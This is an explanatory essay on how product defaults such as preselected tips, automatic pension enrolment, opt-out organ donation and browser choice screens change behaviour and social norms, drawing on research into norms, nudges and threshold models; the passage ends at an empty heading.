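# How product defaults change social norms, and what this means for AI assistants

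## What defaults and social norms are

A default is what a product does when its user has not chosen otherwise. A phone rings aloud until its owner silences it. A café's payment screen may have a 20% tip already selected, so a customer who just presses "pay" leaves 20%. A social norm is a group's informal rule about what is appropriate, required or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes how social pressure and sanctions keep such rules in place. For example, no law in the United States requires tipping, but a customer who leaves nothing may get a cold look.

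A default might change a norm. If enough customers accept a preselected 20% tip, people may come to think of 20% as the usual amount, and later as the decent one. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) similarly argues that early ways of using AI "are likely to quickly aggregate into new institutional and social norms". The report bases this on general principles of behaviour and does not test the steps from early use to norms.

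### Defaults and active choice

The technology writer Kevin Kelly describes a default as an assumption built into a product that the user can change. Ordinary scissors, by contrast, are made for right-handed people, and a left-handed user can't change that. According to Kelly's essay *Triumph of the Default*, published on The Technium, computer scientists began to use the word "default" in the 1960s for the value that a system assigned itself when it started up or when a program failed.

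Products can rarely avoid having defaults, because something must happen when the user does nothing. If a customer ignores the tip question, the screen's designer has already decided whether the screen adds a tip. A screen that adds no tip until the customer asks for one has a default of zero. This default is opt-in, meaning the tip is off until the user turns it on, while the preselected 20% is opt-out, meaning it is on until the user turns it off. Both are setting defaults, which are presets that the user can find and change. An AI assistant also has behaviour defaults, which are the ways it acts when its user gives no instruction, such as whether it asks before acting.

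The main alternative to a default is active choice, where the user must pick an option before going on. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a large American financial company that had adopted this design unintentionally. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to hand in a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. Only 5% failed to do so. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than under the later system, in which employees stayed out of the plan until they telephoned to join. The earlier system still had a default, because the company treated a missing form as a refusal, but it did not publicise this.

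Active choice takes time, it may come at a bad moment, and some people know too little to choose well. In Carroll and colleagues' model, it works best when people's needs differ widely and they tend to put decisions off, while automatic enrolment works better when people know little about finance. A café screen that requires an answer about tipping makes the customer decide while the barista looks on, and someone has still preset the amounts on the buttons. Tipping researchers call these suggested amounts defaults too, although none applies until the customer presses it.

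### Descriptive and injunctive norms

A 20% tip can be normal in the sense that most customers leave it or that most think one should. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) called the first a descriptive norm, meaning what most others do, and the second an injunctive norm, meaning what most others approve or disapprove of. They argued in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, a set of studies on littering in public places, that the two sometimes conflict.

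The exact definitions of social norms refer to beliefs, because people can act only on their impression of what others do and think, which may be wrong. A descriptive norm is what people believe most others do. An injunctive norm is what people believe others approve of and would criticise them for not doing. *Behavioral contagion on social media* (2021) gives organ donation as a case where approval and conduct differ, since many people think it noble but far fewer register as donors.

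Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, builds a theory of norms on such beliefs. Someone who follows a norm holds an empirical expectation, that enough people in the relevant group follow it. They also hold a normative expectation, that enough of those people think one ought to follow it and may punish those who do not. The wish to conform is conditional on both expectations, and if they go, the behaviour goes too. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of a book that Bicchieri published in 2006, states this formally. A rule R for situations of type S is a social norm in a population P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who:

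- know that R exists and applies to S;
- prefer to follow R in S, on condition that they believe enough of P follows it and enough of P expects them to follow it. Some people need to believe, in addition, that others may reward or punish them.

In the café, R might be "tip 20%", S "paying at the counter" and P the people of one town. People differ in how many others they count as "enough", and models of how norms spread start from that variation. Under this definition, a norm can also exist when hardly anyone follows it. If most of the town would tip 20% given the right expectations, but believe that nobody else does, the norm exists but is dormant.

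Bicchieri's terms differ slightly from Cialdini's. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) uses "descriptive norm" for a practice that rests on empirical expectations alone, such as driving on the right. Drivers keep right to avoid crashing, whatever anyone thinks they ought to do.

### Habits, preferences and values

Four customers might each leave a 20% tip for different reasons. The first presses the button out of habit and could not say afterwards how much she left. The second likes the barista and wants him to have the money. The third believes that people who serve others deserve more than their wages, and would say so even to people who disagreed. The fourth would rather keep the money, but he thinks that everybody leaves 20% and that the people behind him in the queue would think badly of him if he left less. Only the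 fourth is following a social norm, although the payment company's records would show four identical tips.

Pressing the button out of routine is a habit, a behaviour that someone repeats in familiar circumstances without making a new decision each time and regardless of what others do. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, give the example of brushing one's teeth. They also distinguish norms from cases where many people respond alike to the same conditions, such as opening umbrellas in the rain. Wanting the barista to have the money is a personal preference. The conviction about wages is a value, something a person considers good or right whether or not others agree. Bicchieri calls this kind of value a personal normative belief.

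Habits and norms are hard to tell apart by watching people, because people often follow norms automatically too. It is easier to tell them apart by asking whether the customer would keep tipping if she learned that nobody else tipped and nobody minded.

Norms and values can also conflict. *The Rules We Live By* cites interviews with Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, all of whom said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases like this, where people wrongly believe that their private views differ from everyone else's. Bicchieri predicts that when values and expectations conflict, expectations will guide behaviour. Everyone in a town could privately resent the 20% tip and still leave it for years, because each person thinks the others approve of it.

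### From a preset to a norm

Suppose that every café in a town switches from no preselected tip to 20%. The change could reach the town's norms in four steps.

| Step | In the café | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The preset changes behaviour | More customers leave 20% | Payment records from cafés with and without the preset |
| The behaviour becomes visible, or people assume it | Customers glimpse the screen of the person ahead, or take the preselected figure as a sign of what people leave | Observation of what customers can see; questions about what they noticed |
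| People revise their beliefs about what others do | Customers think that most people now leave 20% | "Out of 100 customers here, how many leave 20% or more?" |
| People begin to approve or criticise accordingly | A 10% tip starts to look mean | "Does someone who leaves 10% deserve criticism?" and "Out of 100 customers, how many would say so?" |

A default tip can fail to become a social norm at any step. Customers may never see each other's tips, or they may know that the figure was a default and infer nothing from what other people leave. According to Bicchieri, however, people tend to overestimate how far others act on private motives, so an observer may attribute a series of 20% tips to generosity when they resulted from the default. Customers may also believe that most people tip 20% without believing that people should, though Bicchieri thinks people have an ingrained tendency to infer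 what people ought to do from what they do.

A default may provoke resistance in some people while raising the average response. *Default Tips* (Haggag and Paci, 2014) analysed more than 13 million New York taxi rides and found that the suggested amounts had a large effect on what passengers tipped. When the screen showed higher suggestions, however, a larger share of passengers left no card tip. Some of them may have thought the request improper, but payment records don't show what passengers approved of.

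Donkor (2019), in *The Psychic and Cognitive Costs of Tipping*, uses a model to estimate the norm from taxi records. The model assumes that passengers have a belief about the proper tip, feel guilty when they tip less, and spend effort working out any amount that is not on the menu. On those assumptions, the norm is 20% of the fare, and the cost of departing from the menu is about $1.89 on an average fare of $12.17. The estimate is ingenious, but it assumes that passengers have a belief about the norm, and a passenger who pressed the same button every day from habit could leave much the same records.

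### Testing the steps

To learn what people believe about each other, researchers have to ask them. Bicchieri and colleagues recommend separate questions about whether respondents do something, whether they think it is good, how many others they think do it, and how many others they think approve of it. Surveys of attitudes typically leave out the questions about others, so researchers cannot use them to tell a norm from a personal value. Even when surveys include these questions, respondents may give the answer that sounds respectable or assume that others share their views.

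Paying people for correct guesses helps researchers measure what they believe others approve of. In an experiment that Bicchieri and colleagues describe, one player proposed how to divide $10 with another. The options were $5 each, $8 for the proposer and $2 for the other player, or a coin flip between those splits. Proposers earned a dollar for each correct guess about how many of the responding players called an option fair. On average, they guessed that 79% would call the coin flip fair, and 52% did. For the $8 split, they guessed 10%, and the true figure was 22%. Although the average guesses were wrong, proposers who thought more responders would call the coin flip fair were more likely to choose it.

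A survey like this shows which beliefs and behaviours occur together. To show that a preset caused them, researchers need a comparison. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets which version. For example, the café's terminal could randomly show each customer either a preselected 20% tip or no preselected tip. Generous and hurried customers would then be spread about evenly across the two groups, so a difference in tips too large to be luck must come from the screen.

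Randomly assigning individuals to different defaults works well for studying individual behaviour but less well for studying norms. Customers of one café see and talk to each other, so a new belief about the usual tip would spread to both groups and shrink the difference between them. A proper test would randomly assign whole cafés or towns and allow time for norms to change. Andrighetto and Vriens call the field's reliance on short laboratory experiments a serious limitation. They point to a 30-day online experiment that asked participants every day for their decisions, their own beliefs and their expectations of others.

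When researchers cannot assign people to different defaults, they look for a change that somebody made for other reasons and that affected some people but not others. The University of Michigan School of Information describes one such study, by a researcher named Hoover. In 2010 and 2011, two main vendors supplied the payment technology in New York taxis, and one of them raised its suggested tips from 15, 20 and 25% to 20, 25 and 30%. Passengers in the other vendor's taxis served as the comparison. Such a study is sound only if the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike. For the savings plan they studied, Carroll and colleagues state that people hired in early 1997 and early 1998 must have had similar preferences on average, and that nothing else can have affected their saving much.

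A dispute over delivery apps in New York depends on the same condition. In December 2023, as the city began to enforce a minimum pay rate for couriers, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the request for a tip from checkout to after the delivery. (This changed the timing of a prompt, not a preselected amount.) In *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut* (2026), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection blames the new design for the lost tips and notes that tips held steady on rival apps that didn't change their screens. In *Myth vs. Fact* (2026), DoorDash denies hiding the option and says the department itself had suggested tipping after delivery. Restaurant Business, a trade magazine, adds that courier pay had nearly doubled and that the apps had raised their fees, either of which might lead customers to tip less.

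The rival apps are evidence against that explanation, since the pay rule applied to restaurant delivery apps generally. So is the later rise in tips, which doubled after the city began to enforce new tipping rules in January 2026, according to NYC CLC's *NYC Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* (2026), a labour federation's summary of the city's figures. The design very probably changed what people paid, but the payment figures don't measure what New Yorkers think they owe a courier.

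Studies record tips in dollars and beliefs on rating scales, so researchers often convert their results to a common unit. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average:

*d* = (average with the preset − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If customers tip 20% on average with the preset and 18% without it, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, *d* is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. If tips follow a bell curve, the average customer with the preset tips a higher percentage than about 66% of customers without it. *d* describes only the outcome that researchers measured, so a preset with a *d* of 0.4 for tips could have a *d* of zero for beliefs about what other people tip.

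## How strongly a preset option changes what people choose

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why defaults affect choices: people find them easy to accept, read them as recommendations, and judge the alternatives against them. For example, a café customer who sees a preselected 20% tip may leave it there because changing it takes effort or because she reads it as advice. She may also take it as her starting point, so that pressing 10% feels like taking money away from the barista.

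### What each cause predicts

If people keep a default because changing it takes effort, fewer should keep it when changing it gets easier. That effort includes noticing the setting and thinking about it, as well as pressing buttons. The default's effect should almost disappear under active choice, where everyone has to choose. People who stay because of the effort may not like the default, so a reminder or a small payment might be enough to get them to switch.

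People may read a default as advice, and also as a sign of what is normal. If they read it as advice, it should influence them even when one tap would change it, as long as they trust whoever set it. Distrust should weaken or reverse the effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites a study of default settings for products such as keyboards, computers and holiday packages, in which the effect reversed when people were sceptical.

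The loss explanation is that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. In one early study of defaults, researchers asked whether drivers wanted car insurance that included the right to sue. The right may seem worth more to drivers who already have it and would have to give it up than to drivers who would have to add it. If so, the default should matter even when changing it is easy and nobody trusts the insurer, and it should matter most when people feel that the preset option is already theirs.

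### The average effect

White and colleagues start from a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which pooled the results of 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

Default studies often count how many people choose an option, so it helps to convert *d* into percentages. Suppose people choose between A and B, and that without a default they would split evenly. Suppose also that their inclination towards A follows a bell curve, and that each person picks A if their inclination is above zero. A *d* of 0.68 means that the average inclination towards A is 0.68 standard deviations higher when A is the default than when B is. If both defaults pull equally hard, each moves people by half of that, or 0.34. Writing Φ(*x*) for the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*:

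share choosing A when A is the default = Φ(0.34) ≈ 63%

share choosing A when B is the default = Φ(−0.34) ≈ 37%

The default therefore decides the outcome for about 26 people in every 100. It decides fewer when most people already lean one way. If only 10% would choose A without a default, the same *d* means that about 17% choose A when it is the default and about 5% when the alternative is.

Effects varied very widely around the average, from about −0.5 to 2 across the 58 studies, and real differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 98% of the variation. Most studies found a positive effect, several found no clear effect, and two found a negative one. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones, but together all the features that Jachimowicz and colleagues examined reduced the unexplained variation by only 6.7%. An experiment with read receipts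 found no default effect. In a study of parents deciding whether to vaccinate their sons against human papillomavirus, 75% accepted when they had to opt in and only 52% when they had to opt out.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also used the variation to compare the three causes. Defaults had larger effects in studies where people could read them as advice or as the existing state of affairs. Ease made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence that ease doesn't matter, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in many others. The researchers also defined ease narrowly, as keeping the preselected option because it was easier than choosing another.

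### Publication bias

The average effect in published studies can be too high if researchers and journals leave disappointing results unpublished. Suppose twenty small trials test a default that does nothing. A few will show an effect by luck, and if only those are published, a reader will conclude that the default works.

The main dispute about this concerns nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any or significantly altering their cost. Defaults, reminders and simpler letters are all nudges. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues reported an average effect size of *d* = 0.45 from 455 effects in 214 publications, according to its abstract as quoted in *How effective is nudging? #2*. Later discussions of the same work use a figure of 0.43, from 447 effects.

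Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that estimates how many results are missing. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04 for all nudges, and from 0.58 to 0.12 for the group that includes defaults, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The data for that group fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They were pessimistic about nudges in general but made an exception for defaults, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

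These corrections depend on an assumption about unpublished results. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. If true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve centred near zero, researchers must have left many negative results unpublished. The published pattern could also arise if most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) argues that the published data cannot distinguish these two possibilities. It estimates that the average effect among nudges that work in the intended direction is between 0.26 and 0.44, depending on the model. Because that average excludes the failures, it is of limited use to someone who can't tell in advance which nudges will work.

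Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging such different studies. In one of the meta-analysis's food studies, cafeteria customers ate more pasta when the portion was 50% larger (*d* = 3.08). In another, a menu listed its vegetarian dishes separately (*d* = −0.24). The mean of these two effects does not predict either one. Simmons and colleagues also suggest that publication bias can work in the opposite direction, since researchers may not bother to test a default whose effect seems obvious.

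A better check is to use a complete set of trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of two teams that test nudges for American federal and local government. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each group that received a nudge, against about 10,000 in the government trials, so an academic trial needed a large effect, or luck, to produce a statistically significant result. They estimate that academic trials with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of publication. Correcting for this lowered the academic average to 3.2 points. Differences in the nudges explained part of the remaining gap, since academics more often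 approached people in person, while governments sent letters and emails.

The comparison left out defaults because the government teams could rarely change them. DellaVigna and Linos believe that defaults have larger effects than the nudges they counted, but they too cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this. If studies of defaults went through the same selection, 0.68 is too high. A true average of zero seems unlikely, because the effect also appears in very large sets of records, such as those for pension enrolment and taxi tips, which don't depend on a lucky small sample.

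### When people have time to decide

White and colleagues tested whether defaults work mainly on people in a hurry. In their first experiment, 122 online workers earned an extra ten cents and could give it to a children's cancer charity. Half would donate the money unless they clicked on a smiley face, and the other half would keep it unless they clicked. Later experiments controlled how long participants had to decide, giving some only two seconds. Across the experiments, when time was short, people were more likely to donate if donating was the default. When they had longer, the default made little or no difference.

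This fits the effort explanation, although a two-second limit is an extreme case because some participants may have wanted to switch and been too slow. The effect also appeared among people who did not know that their time was limited, so it doesn't depend on feeling rushed. However, ten cents is a small stake, and decision time had made no difference in two earlier experiments, on light bulbs and hotel amenities. White and colleagues argue that nobody in those experiments had to decide quickly enough for a difference to show.

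Defaults can also work on people who have plenty of time to decide. Employees typically have weeks to think about a pension plan, yet the default strongly affects how many join. One explanation is that employees may not use that time to think about the choice. Another comes from the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, which concludes that susceptibility to nudges depends on whether people already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately.

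### Organ donation

In a 2003 experiment by Johnson and Goldstein, participants imagined moving to a new American state and said whether they would be organ donors. With an opt-in form, 42% agreed, and with an opt-out form, 82% did. By the conversion above, this is a *d* of about 1.1, well over the average for defaults. When participants had to choose without a preset option, 79% agreed. Most participants apparently had no objection to donating, but many didn't say so when they had to opt in.

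Countries with opt-out systems for organ donation have, on average, about six times the donor registration rate of other countries, according to Güntürkün and colleagues. But these systems count everyone who has not objected, so registration will be high whatever citizens think about donation, and a transplant requires much more than registration.

*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) compares results in England and the Netherlands, which both changed to opt-out organ donation in 2020. English law now assumes that most adults consent unless they have said otherwise, but nurses still ask the family, who can refuse. When the dead person had left no decision, fewer than half of families agreed. The overall rate of family consent fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. The number of deceased donors in England fell from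 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025.

The new law probably did not cause this decline. A government-commissioned evaluation came to that conclusion, and the period also included the pandemic and a steep fall in public satisfaction with the health service. Still, the law did not bring the increase its supporters had hoped for.

The Dutch government asked every adult to register a decision about organ donation and entered "no objection" for anyone who did not reply. By January 2026, 24% of adults were registered as "no objection", 34% had said yes, 31% had said no, and the rest had left the decision to somebody else. Families refused in more than half of the "no objection" cases. Asking everyone also produced more refusals. Among potential donors in intensive care, the share with a registered "no" rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. The consent rate across all potential donors was 33.8% before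 the change and 35.8% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Registering under an opt-in system is evidence that a person wanted to donate. Under an opt-out system, someone who never recorded a choice may have agreed, been indifferent or not known about the law, so a grieving family has little evidence of what the person wanted. Hospitals also affect donation rates. Spain had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022, far more than England, which had a similar law. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* lists intensive-care capacity and transplant services among the possible reasons for such differences.

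Güntürkün and colleagues compared all six countries in their data that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 (counting the nations of the United Kingdom separately) with 18 that kept opt-in. The switch was associated with 1.21 more deceased donors per million people each year, a 7% rise that could be due to chance, and 4.59 fewer living donors per million, a 29% fall. Living donors usually give a kidney. The researchers' surveys and experiments suggest a reason for the fall: people who believe opt-out has solved the organ shortage are less willing to donate to friends and strangers.

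The overall fall in living donors is less certain when each country is examined separately. It is statistically clear only in England, Scotland and the Netherlands, which all changed their laws in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals. The estimates for Slovakia, Argentina and Wales also show a fall but are too imprecise to rule out no change. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) offers a different explanation for fewer living donors. Using data from 26 countries, it finds that opt-in countries have a higher rate of living donation and attributes half of the difference to a smaller supply of organs from the dead. In this explanation, relatives respond to an actual shortage, whereas Güntürkün and colleagues found that the default affected willingness to help friends and strangers but not close family.

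### Pension saving

The standard pension example comes from a 2001 study by Madrian and Shea. When an American employer enrolled new staff in its retirement plan unless they opted out, 86% took part, compared with 50% when staff had to opt in. This effect also has a *d* of about 1.1. But an employer who introduces automatic enrolment presumably wants people to have more money when they retire, and enrolment is only the first step towards that.

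Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tracked employees' savings at nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Automatic escalation raises an employee's contribution rate over time unless the employee opts out. The researchers compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after a change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. They subtracted withdrawals and any employer contributions that each person lost by leaving too soon, then converted the remaining savings into a constant yearly rate.

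On this measure, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income, which is $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. Automatic escalation added 0.2% where a firm already had automatic enrolment. Across all nine firms, the average gain was 0.6% of income. It would have been 2.6% if calculated from first-year contributions alone, as earlier research suggested.

Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the difference:

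- Employees who had to opt in raised their contributions faster than those whom the firm had enrolled automatically, so much of the gap closed without any default.
- Many people opted out of escalation. Across 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third.
- Many employees left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions.
- People who left a firm withdrew 42% of their balances in cash.

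Nine firms are a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. Acceptance of escalation was also unusually low at these firms. When Choi and colleagues instead used the higher acceptance rates from a much larger set of plans, the effect of escalation alone rose to 0.9% of income, still far below the older figures.

The early finding that the default changed who enrolled still holds. But the default had much less effect on decisions people made later, when they changed jobs or needed cash.

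### Browsers and search engines

Phones come with a preset browser. In March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act began to require a choice screen, on which phone users pick a browser from a list. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared daily use of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 other countries. From 15 months after the change onwards, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on Apple's iOS and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the change.

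Much of this difference probably comes from how many people saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing users when they opened Safari, while Google showed it mainly on new phones. Akesson and colleagues estimate very roughly that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw a choice screen. Apple later began putting the chosen browser in Safari's place on the home screen, whereas Google's Chrome usually kept its place on Android. Part of the increase on iOS may therefore come from the icon's more convenient position.

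The 113% growth started from a small base. An average of about 870,000 copies of Firefox were in use each day on Apple devices across the EU during the four-year study. The researchers had no data on other browsers, so they could not say how much share Safari lost. The data came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and employs two of the researchers.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an American experiment that helps explain why people stay with a search engine. The team recruited desktop computer users, 96% of whom used Google, and recorded their searches for two months. They randomly assigned the Google users to groups and measured how much each group used Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

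| What the researchers did with Google users | Share of searches on Bing a month or more later |
|---|---|
| Left their search engine alone | about 1% |
| Asked them to choose a default search engine | 2.5% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

The shares include people who turned the money down.

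Active choice alone led only 1.2% of Google users to switch to Bing. Bing's share in that group still more than doubled at first, from 0.7% to 1.9%, in line with the Firefox result. Both studies are consistent with a choice screen that multiplies the use of a small rival while most people keep what they had. Among people who already used Bing, 14% switched to Google when asked to choose, so inertia had been holding back a larger share of Bing users than of Google users.

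Trying Bing made a much larger difference than being asked to choose. Among Google users who accepted the money and used Bing for two weeks, a third kept it when the researchers asked them to choose again. Of those who stayed and answered a later survey, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Before the experiment, Google users had underrated Bing because they hardly used it. A default can therefore keep people from learning what the alternatives are like, in addition to its effects through effort, advice and loss.

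Inertia mattered too, mostly through inattention. The people who used Bing for two days got no later reminder to choose. Two months later, those who had accepted the offer still made 46% of their searches on Bing. When people who had stayed with Bing were asked why, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much trouble, and 38% said they wanted to keep it. Using a model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that changing the setting takes almost no effort, but that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine.

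The model predicts that Bing's share would rise only from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, could switch at no cost and knew how good both search engines were. The other 76% of people would still prefer Google, though many only slightly. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%.

The evidence that people prefer Google for its search results is weaker. For some participants, the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, so that the best links came last. These participants rated Bing lower, but their use of it fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance, though the true fall could be as large as 9 points. The participants were also younger and better educated than American adults in general, and changing search engines may be harder on a phone.

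Changing the default would move far more people than a choice screen. In the model, making Bing the default in every browser raises its share by 39 points, but leaves users worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many would stay with a search engine they like less. Making Bing the default temporarily and then asking people to choose lowers Google's share by 15 points and leaves users about as well off as before.

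An American court took a different approach in September 2025. Its ruling lets Google keep paying to be the default search engine, under contracts of at most one year, but requires it to share some search data with competitors, according to Kandula, Cohney and Mayer's *Competition by Design*. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click only from 23.5% to 24.8%, and that very few people would switch search engines as a result.

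## How a common behaviour becomes an expected one

A default can determine what most people do for years without anyone expecting it of others. Few people mind which search engine a stranger uses, for example. But a default can also influence what people believe others do and approve of, even before they see how others behave, because they infer this from the default itself.

### What people infer from a preset

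*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, which found that people treat a default as a clue to the views of whoever chose it. If policymakers had made every person a donor unless the person objected, participants thought those policymakers were more likely to be willing to donate themselves and to believe that others ought to donate. This inference was reasonable, because when participants played the policymaker, those who were willing to donate chose that default more often.

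A later study of 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, replicated three of the four experiments and added a condition with no default. Participants guessed at the policymakers' views even when there was no default. They saw having no default as more like not enrolling people by default than like enrolling them. A default that does something on the user's behalf therefore seems to be a stronger signal than one that does nothing.

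A designer may recommend something that other people don't do or approve of. In *Doing good by doing nothing*, Everett, Caviola and colleagues (2015) tested whether people also infer from a default what others do and approve of. They gave online workers a 50-cent bonus and told some that, "as a default", it would go to charity, and others that it would go to them. Participants had to click an answer in both cases, so the default saved them little effort. Afterwards, they estimated how many others would donate and rated how far they agreed that most people think others should donate.

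| Charity and default | Donated | Expected share of others donating | Agreement that most people think others should donate (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-poverty charity, donate | 35% | 50% | 5.01 |
| Anti-poverty charity, keep the money | 20% | 38% | 4.16 |
| Greenpeace, donate | 23% | 41% | 4.43 |
| Greenpeace, keep the money | 11% | 33% | 4.08 |

In both experiments, participants expected more donations when donating was the default. They also perceived more approval of donating to the anti-poverty charity, but for Greenpeace the difference could be due to chance. Expected donations and perceived approval both rose again in a third experiment, which used a ticked box. The donation rates reported for that experiment, 81% under one default and 19% under the other, do not fit the paper's own test statistic, so the table is a safer guide to the effect on giving.

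Participants answered the questions about other people after making their own decision, so those who had just donated may have assumed that others would too. But this can hardly explain the whole difference. The anti-poverty default changed the decisions of about 15 people in 100 and raised the average estimate by 12 percentage points. If the rise had come only from those 15, each would have had to raise their estimate by about 80 points.

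It is less clear that these beliefs caused the donations. A statistical analysis of the first experiment suggested that they did, but the Greenpeace experiment gave no such evidence. In the third experiment, only beliefs about what others do seemed to matter.

In a fourth experiment, 136 participants read about a fictional Swedish charity tax that citizens either had to opt into or could opt out of. They then divided a real dollar between themselves and a charity, with no default. Those who had read about the opt-out tax gave 43 cents on average, and those who had read about the opt-in tax gave 29. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to a norm that participants inferred from the tax and applied to their own decision. But they did not measure perceived norms in this experiment, and the two groups supported the tax about equally.

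A default can also change how demanding an act seems. Everett and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Davidai, Gilovich and Ross on what organ donation means to people under opt-in and opt-out systems. In an opt-in country, people considered donation morally similar to leaving half of one's wealth to charity, while in an opt-out country they considered it more like letting others go ahead in a queue or giving some time to help the poor.

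People tend to get less credit for doing what everyone expects, which fits the results of a survey of 435 people by Güntürkün and colleagues. Respondents in Austria, where organ donation is opt-out, expected donating to do less for their reputation than respondents in Germany, where it is opt-in, though the two countries may differ in other ways too.

### Thresholds

When people respond to each other's behaviour, a default's effect can last after the default is gone. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the share of a group they must see act before they join in. His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 join. If the person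 with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

To calculate the outcome, let *r*(*t*) be the share of people taking part at time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

Participation settles where *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Suppose a messaging app has a feature that 20% of users always keep on and 10% always turn off. The other 70% keep it on only if at least half of the other users do. *F*(*r*) is then 20% when *r* is below 50%, and 90% when *r* is 50% or more. Granovetter's basic model lets people join but not leave. App users can do both, so here everyone reconsiders in each round.

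| What the company does | On at the start | After one round | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships the feature off | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Ships it on | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Ships it on, then off for new users only (100,000 join 1 million) | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Ships it on, then turns it off for everyone | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The users have the same preferences in every row. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on such models at about the same time, also found that more than one outcome may be stable.

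Changing the preset for new users has no lasting effect here because newcomers see that most people have the feature on. The 70% who care what most people do then turn it on, as do the 20% who always want it. The share of users with the feature on would fall below half only if more than 800,000 newcomers joined the million existing users before anyone changed their setting.

In practice, some newcomers would never open the settings. If a share *q* of them leave the feature off for this reason, and newcomers eventually replace all the old users, the share with the feature on falls towards 0.9 × (1 − *q*). This is below half only if *q* is more than about 44%. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine. If *q* were also 34%, the share would fall to 59%, so the preset for new users would have reduced use but most users would still have the feature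 on.

Turning the feature off for everyone works in the model because the 70% see that nobody has it on. Real users would remember that most people used to have it on. If they expected the others to turn it back on, they would do so themselves, and use would return to 90%. A company that wanted the reset to last might have to change what users expect each other to do, as well as the setting.

The lasting difference between 20% and 90% also depends on the 70% all having the same threshold. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, *F*(*r*) would be 0.2 + 0.7*r*, and use would settle at 67% whether the feature shipped on or off. The preset would affect only how long this took. A company cannot tell from usage figures alone which case applies. It would have to ask users what they would do if 30%, 50% or 70% of others had the feature on, or vary the share they saw.

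### Tipping points in conventions

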